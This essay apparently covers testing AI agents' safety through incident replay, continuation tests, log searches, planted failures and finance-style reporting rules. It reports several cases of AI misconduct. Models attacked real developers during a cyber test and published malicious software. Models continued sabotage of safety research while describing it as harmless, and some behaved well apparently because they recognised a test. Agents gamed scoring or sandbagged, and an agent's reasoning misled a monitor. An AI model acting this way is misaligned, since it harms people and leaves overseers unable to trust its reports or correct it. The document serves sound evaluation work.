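Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run, but Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would have been wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly expected it not to work. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might therefore attack. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of room for text before the test was over. Each model repeated the same 100 scenarios, so the 300 Opus 5.5 runs without an attack put the upper limit on its attack rate between 1% and 3%, depending on how closely repeated runs of a scenario resemble each other.

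Anthropic's simulation of its earlier incident ranked the models in the same order as AISI's scenarios, but the rates were very different. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those two newer models had scored 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. In Anthropic's test, they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Neither set of figures can be used as a harm rate for real use.

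XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test.

There is some evidence for each explanation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. Because this was an experiment, it is stronger evidence than the trend from older to newer models, but such training might also make a model quicker to recognise an alignment test. In support of AISI's explanation, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Based on the transcripts of the rebuilt incident, Järviniemi and colleagues think that suspecting a test may explain part of Opus 5.5's good behaviour.

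Both explanations could be right. Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test wouldn't cleanly separate their effects, because a model may be most likely to suspect a test in the scenarios that tempt it most. A more convincing experiment would make the scenarios realistic enough that the newer models no longer suspected a test, then check whether they still held back.

Recognition can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise against dismissing attacks by such models. The July incident supports their advice, because Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated when they were real people.

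### From a rebuilt incident to a safety claim

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 complete runs, about 21%, but in 25 of 25 trials that resumed from the moment before the attack. The second figure is higher because the restart skips everything that had to go wrong first. The harm rate in deployment is

harm rate = share of sessions that reach the dangerous position × share of those in which the agent then does harm

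Reconstructing an incident lets a company estimate how often its agent fails in that situation, but not how often the situation arises. Suppose a customer-service agent once invented a manager's approval so that it could close a difficult case before a deadline. The company rebuilds the episode, and the agent invents the approval in 20 of 25 trials. If one session in 500 leads to such a situation, the harm rate is about one in 625 sessions. If one in 50,000 does, the rate is about one in 62,500. The company can't find out which rate is right by running more trials of the same episode.

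The trials are much more useful for finding causes. If the company removes the deadline and the agent invents an approval in only 2 of 25 trials, the deadline was an important cause. The company can then search its logs for other sessions with a deadline and a missing approval, which would also help estimate the unknown first term.

A repaired agent that passes all 25 trials has been tested in only one situation. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one and expects other gaps remain. AISI's 100 scenarios cover more situations than a single rebuilt episode does. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI used scenarios of this kind to test that model before its public release. But all 100 are security challenges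 with a similar temptation, so they provide little evidence about an agent that handles refunds. Rebuilt incidents also lose value once models have read about them, and Anthropic has published the full transcript of its Mythos 5 case.

### Continuing a failure that something else began

Some tests place the candidate partway through a failure it had no part in. The tester writes or records the opening of an episode in which an agent is already doing something wrong, and the candidate continues from there. Testers can then study failures that a model has never been seen to start.

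AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* combined the two approaches. When four Claude models received ordinary research tasks, none sabotaged the work. For the continuation test, AISI had a separate model write episodes in which a research agent reasoned about sabotage and began to carry it out. AISI cut these episodes off at various points and gave them to the four Claude models as their own task history. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

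Like any restart in which one model continues another's work, this test doesn't give a harm rate for whole episodes. AISI thinks a model that readily continues sabotage might be more likely to start it in an untested situation, but calls that relationship unclear.

The way the models continued may be more worrying than how often they did. When the earlier steps included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A tester who read only the final reports could have missed most of these cases.

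In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) used fixed prefixes to study more ordinary accidents. They started with 157 recorded episodes in which an agent's normal work created a risk, and cut each at the step where the risk appeared. They also cut some just before the dangerous action. They then changed one feature of the situation at a time. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight, and the tester changes what the computer is running from video-editing software to an intensive care monitor. This produced 1,249 test items, and 20 models each wrote the next thought and action.

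The models acted unsafely much more often when they couldn't do what the user asked without causing harm. The best commercial models did so in 27% to 40% of those cases, compared with 5% to 7% when a safe way existed. General open-weight models acted unsafely in 58% to 83% of cases without a safe way and 12% to 22% of cases with one. Some runs in AISI's incident similarly had no permitted solution. A log made up mostly of requests that the agent could safely fulfil would therefore make the agent look safer than it is.

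Once no one could review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe responses became unsafe. Part of that change may be random variation, and rerunning the unchanged episodes as a control would show how much. The test also ends after one action, so it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake and undo it.

### Whether the model notices the change of author

In both tests, the candidate reads steps it didn't write, in a format that presents them as its own. If it notices, it may disown those steps more readily than ones it had written, or conclude that it is being tested. Either response would make the measured rate too low. If it doesn't notice, it may treat the steps as a plan it has already accepted.

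There is little evidence on whether models can recognise that another author wrote the earlier steps, and it is mostly indirect. AISI found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real deployment data when asked. Unfamiliar earlier steps might have been one clue, but the models could also have relied on other artificial details. AISI's summary doesn't include a separate figure for recognising another author.

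In the rebuilt July incident, the summary described Mythos 5's own work, so the other nine models were given another model's attack to continue. Mythos 5 continued most consistently, which would fit a tendency to persist with one's own plans. But Mythos 5 also attacked most often in the 100 written scenarios, where no model was continuing its own work, so authorship can't explain its whole lead.

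A direct test would have each model continue its own failures and another model's from matched points, and ask separate copies of each model which steps that model had written. The customer-service company could use its existing logs to run this test on common mistakes, such as quoting the wrong delivery date. The test is harder to run for sabotage, because a model that has never started any has no sabotage of its own to continue.

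### Searching old logs for missed incidents

Investigators can reconstruct only the incidents they know about. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents and found three. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a group of runs with internet access that it had missed in its earlier search. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

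The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, so reading the selected ones more carefully would not have revealed incidents in transcripts the agents missed. Anthropic therefore ran the two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts mentioned earlier. The first stage passed 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

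The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. The people who designed the search also already knew about these four, and its first filter would have excluded any incident that left no trace of internet access.

A company can estimate how many incidents it has missed by running two searches that work in different ways:

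estimated total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

If one search finds 12 improper refunds, another finds 10, and 6 appear in both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. The two searches together found 16, so about 4 have not been found. The estimate assumes that the searches miss cases independently. If both tend to miss the same well-disguised cases, the true number is higher.

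Records other than transcripts can help reveal incidents. AISI discovered its incident because security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and only then began reading the agent's transcript. It has since searched about 40,000 of its old evaluation transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

An agent's reasoning can also lead an AI reviewer to dismiss a real incident. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published malicious software, because its reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. Yet copies of Mythos 5 that saw only single tool results had identified most of them as real. It may therefore be worth searching a log twice, once with the agent's reasoning, which can reveal an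 intention to deceive, and once with only its actions and their results.

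## Rules for reporting replay results

People outside a company see only the test results it chooses to publish, and a manager who approves a release may see little more. Finance has had this problem with backtests for decades. In response, researchers wrote voluntary protocols and regulators made rules on advertising. Most of these protocols and rules have a close counterpart for agents.

### A protocol for backtests

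*A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning* (Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz, 2018) starts with a trading strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U in that position. Between 1963 and 2015, the strategy earned nearly 6% a year beyond what market movements would explain, and it did even better after 1988 than in the earlier years used to develop it. It came from a search through thousands of letter combinations, so it shows that a meaningless rule can pass a hold-out test if someone tries enough rules.

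Their protocol has seven headings.

| Heading | What a trading researcher should do | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Have an economic reason before looking at the data, and distrust reasons invented afterwards | State in advance why a change should reduce harm |
| Multiple testing | Record every variable and combination tried | Record every model, instruction and setting tried |
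| Data and sample | Fix the period in advance, check the data, justify every adjustment and exclusion | Fix the log and the grader in advance, and keep runs that crashed or timed out |
| Cross-validation | Regard only live trading as truly out-of-sample, don't repair a rule to fit the hold-out, include trading costs and data revisions | Use the final log once, and include delays and tool faults |
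| Model dynamics | Allow for structural change and crowding, and avoid adjusting a live model | Allow for new users and attackers, and retest after each repair |
| Complexity | Limit the number of variables, prefer simple models, find out how they reach their predictions | Prefer fewer instructions and tools, and check why the agent behaved well |
| Research culture | Reward good research rather than winning results, and supervise delegated work | Don't reward testers for clean results, and check any tests that coding agents write |

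Trials are hard to count because tests that researchers could have run also matter. Twenty variables form 190 possible pairs, and Arnott and colleagues want researchers to allow for all of them, even if they tried only two. They also describe a researcher with a list of 20 variables who finds that the first one works and stops. The researcher ran only one test but would have gone on down the list if it had failed, so the result is more likely to be due to luck than a single test suggests. The same problem applies to a developer who stops at the first instruction that seems to fix a failure.

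In their protocol, Arnott and colleagues ask researchers to give a reason for a rule before testing it, because statistical tests alone can let strange rules through. They cite a search of 2.1 million strategies in which 17 survived a strict correction for the number of trials. One of the 17 divided a measure of a company's debt and preferred shares by its rental commitments four years ahead.

The advice against adjusting a live trading model doesn't apply well to AI agents. A trader can wait out a bad month, but a company whose agent is paying improper refunds has to intervene. It should then treat the repaired agent as a new candidate.

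### Advertising a record that nobody earned

F-Squared Investments sold a strategy called AlphaSector, which moved money between funds for different industries according to price trends. It advertised a successful record going back to 2001 and described that record as "not backtested". But nobody had used the strategy in the early years. The record for those years was a backtest, which was miscalculated because it used trading signals before they could have existed. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, the error inflated the results by about 350%. In December 2014 F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million.

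In 2016 the SEC also penalised 13 advisers that had repeated F-Squared's claims to their own clients without getting enough evidence for them. A business that buys an agent and passes on the vendor's test results could mislead its customers in the same way.

In December 2020, the SEC adopted a broader rule that covers hypothetical performance, meaning results, such as backtests, that none of an investment adviser's real portfolios achieved. An adviser that advertises such results needs policies to ensure that they are relevant to the audience's likely finances and goals. The adviser must also explain how it calculated the results, what it assumed, and the risks of relying on them.

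Anyone reporting on an agent's safety should label each figure as coming from replay, simulation or live use, and consider who will rely on it. A harm rate from replayed shopping conversations isn't relevant to a hospital that wants to buy the same agent. OpenAI's system cards already identify their replay figures as estimates, but a salesperson who quotes one may leave that out.

### Whether the rules changed behaviour

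There is little evidence that the finance rules worked. Advisers had to comply with the SEC's rule from November 2022. In September 2023 the SEC penalised nine advisers for putting hypothetical performance on public websites without the required policies, and it penalised five more in April 2024. These cases show that some firms broke the rule, but not how many others stopped advertising backtests because of it.

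Nobody enforces the research protocol. Kong and colleagues reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025, long after the protocol appeared, and only about a quarter mentioned look-ahead bias. A shortage of tools may be part of the reason. Kong and colleagues also surveyed 112 researchers and practitioners, and 74% of the 50 who answered every required question said that ready-to-use evaluation tools were scarce or didn't exist.

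One of the rules, registering plans in advance, has better evidence from medicine. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting. Other things changed too, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

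### Who already follows such rules for agents

The least followed rule is to report how many configurations the developer tried. Arena comes closest to following it, with a promise to mark a leaderboard score as provisional if the developer tested more than 10 versions at once. Counting configurations should be easier for agent developers than it was for traders, because the software that runs each replay can keep the count automatically.

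Keeping one log for a single final test is common in machine-learning competitions. Kaggle, which hosts them, hides entrants' scores on some of the data until the end, then uses those scores for the final ranking. The customer-service company could copy this by giving its newest log to people who don't work on the agent and asking them for one final result.

OpenAI registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before checking them. Zhao and colleagues also registered how close a prediction had to be to count as a match. For their two gates that refuse risky calls, they allowed an error of 1.5 percentage points in the harm rate, and the restarts differed from the predictions by 0.9 and 0.7 points. Researchers who don't set a margin in advance may be tempted to call almost any result a match.

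Some testers already match the environment to the moment being replayed. Jia does this for market data with monthly economic snapshots, and OpenAI does it for code by giving its tool simulator the files as they were during the original session.

Dated safety claims are also becoming more common. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review came out in November, so readers can see that its verdict was already almost four months old.

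Readers also need to know when to stop relying on the evidence, which its date alone doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues say a claim should end early after an undeclared change to a tool, to the software that serves the model, or to the model behind an unchanged name. A claim also needs a final date, because customers can change without announcement.

The last rule is to compare the prediction with live results afterwards. Bank supervisors require this, and OpenAI did it publicly for GPT-5.4. Live use can also affect how much confidence to place in other evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

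### Regression replay

Developers use regression replay to check whether a repair removed a fault and whether a later change brings it back. They run the changed code against a recorded incident.

Developers using Chronicle, the software by Chawla and Koul described earlier, mark each point where the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Chronicle stores the input and output at each point. To test a repaired refund tool, it supplies the model's recorded request, actually runs the repaired tool, and checks whether the tool refuses. The test stops with an error if the number of calls changes. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Deterministic Cut-Point Replay Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) mentions two other ways to handle unexpected calls, returning a controlled error or letting safe calls through.

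The check doesn't detect when the same calls run in a different order, and any call the developer forgot to mark runs live. Chawla and Koul therefore recommend a sandbox for destructive tools.

Their tests caught 51 of the 192 small alterations they made to the repaired tools. The recordings could not have exposed another 110, because those alterations did not change the tool's behaviour on the recorded input. Of the 82 that did, the tests caught 62%. The 31 they missed changed only details that the tests ignored, such as a status label, and the altered tools still blocked the unsafe action. The tests also accepted 30 harmless rewordings. The tests for all six incidents ran in about 4 milliseconds in total without calling a model, so a team can repeat them after every code change.

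In one incident, an agent based the size of a refund on the order number, and the fix was a cap on refunds. A passing replay test supports the claim that the cap still blocks that refund. It doesn't measure the rate of harm or show how a new model would behave, because the test reuses the model's recorded request.

### Shadow running and staged release

Between replay and full release, a company can test the candidate on live conversations by running it in shadow. The existing agent serves the customer while the candidate receives the same messages and proposes its own replies and tool calls. The company records the proposals but doesn't carry them out. The candidate can't have read about these conversations in training, and the order records are current.

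Shadow running is still an open-loop test, because each new customer message responds to the current agent. The risk to customers is small if the software blocks the candidate's actions, but if it misses one, a customer might receive two refunds. Even read-only calls give another system access to private records and add load to the company's tools.

A staged release gives the candidate control of a small share of real conversations, preferably chosen at random, and increases the share if all goes well. This is a closed-loop test with real customers, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed.

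Suppose the company handles 100,000 refund requests a week and the candidate wrongly refuses or grants 1 in 1,000. Under the rule of three, a limit of 2 in 10,000 requires 15,000 requests. With 1% of the traffic, the candidate would take 15 weeks to handle that many and make about one harmful mistake a week. With 10%, it would take a week and a half. Either trial would cause about 15 mistakes if completed, but the slower one gives the company more time to react. If a mistake takes three weeks to discover, the faster trial will be over before the first report arrives, while the company could stop the slower one after about four mistakes.

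Giving an agent a small share of traffic doesn't limit every kind of harm. An agent that serves 1% of customers can still delete a database that holds every customer's orders. Zhao and colleagues mention a provider that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data. The company should put such protections in place before the first stage. Fraudsters may also ignore a candidate agent that few of them encounter, then find its weaknesses once it serves everyone.

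### Would the test have found the danger?

A clean result could mean that the agent is safe or that the test can't detect the problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. But they base this mainly on the models' limited abilities. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

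In March, METR had raised a similar doubt about the Opus 4.6 assessment. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Such misses are useful evidence about a test, but a company can measure its test's detection rate more directly by planting failures and counting how many the test finds.

The easiest test is to insert conversations with known improper refunds into the sample and see whether the grader flags them, but this checks only the grader. To check the whole replay, the company could train a copy of the candidate to misbehave in a particular way and give it to testers who don't know what to look for. Suppose the copy pays any refund when a customer mentions a lawyer, and customers mention one in 1 of every 5,000 conversations. About one in seven replays of 10,000 conversations would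 contain no such customer, so even a perfect grader would find nothing in those replays.

People can also play the misbehaving agent. METR (2026) describes a researcher doing this in an exercise to test a company's monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a developer should test six claims, including that the developer's monitors would detect an AI agent operating there without authorisation.

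Planted failures may be easier to find than real ones, because people can only plant the kinds of failure they have imagined. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of cases where agents gamed their task's scoring, and 71% to 81% of cases where agents deliberately underperformed. All the underperformance was synthetic, so the detection rate for real underperformance could be quite different.

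The auditors also raised about three false alarms for every two real catches. The ratio would probably be far worse in ordinary use, where misconduct is rarer. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will read about 100 false alarms for each real case. The company should therefore plant both harmful cases and harmless ones that look suspicious, and include the staff's review in the test.

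### A weak claim rewritten

Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. For example, the headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Such wording may be hard to avoid for catastrophic risks, but a company can be more exact about the risks of an agent that handles refunds.

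Suppose the customer-service company announces, "We replayed real conversations with our new agent and found no improper refunds, so it is safe to release." Readers can't tell how many conversations the company replayed, whether it had used the same ones to choose the agent, or whether its grader could detect an improper refund.

Suppose the company in fact replayed 25,000 refund requests and found no failures. It also planted 200 improper promises, of which the grader caught 184. Both results are uncertain, so to be 95% confident overall, the company allows a 2.5% chance of error for each. With that allowance, the grader catches at least 87% of failures, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7:

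upper limit = 3.7 ÷ (25,000 × 0.87) ≈ 1.7 in 10,000

The company could then write:

> With 95% confidence, our new agent would promise an improper refund in at most 1.7 of every 10,000 replies to refund requests like those we received in March. We drew 25,000 of that month's 400,000 requests at random, restored the order records to the time of each request, and had the agent write one reply to each. We found no improper promises. We had tried 50 versions of the agent on last year's log and chose this one before opening the March log, which we used once. The limit allows for failures that our grader misses, based on 200 planted examples. We assume that real failures are no harder to recognise than the planted ones, that customers will make similar requests of the new agent, and that the agent behaves the same in a replay as in live use. The claim doesn't cover later replies in a conversation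 or organised fraud. It expires on 30 June, or earlier if we change the model, instructions, tools or refund policy. By 31 May we will publish the rate of improper promises that the same grader finds in live use.

This meets a target of 2 in 10,000, but a single failure would have raised the limit to about 2.6 in 10,000. Even an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, half the permitted rate, would have only about a 10% chance of passing. Arnott and colleagues point out that a researcher can avoid every false positive by rejecting every strategy, and a test this small comes close to doing that. If the company replayed 100,000 requests, it could accept up to nine failures, and the same agent would pass more than half the time.
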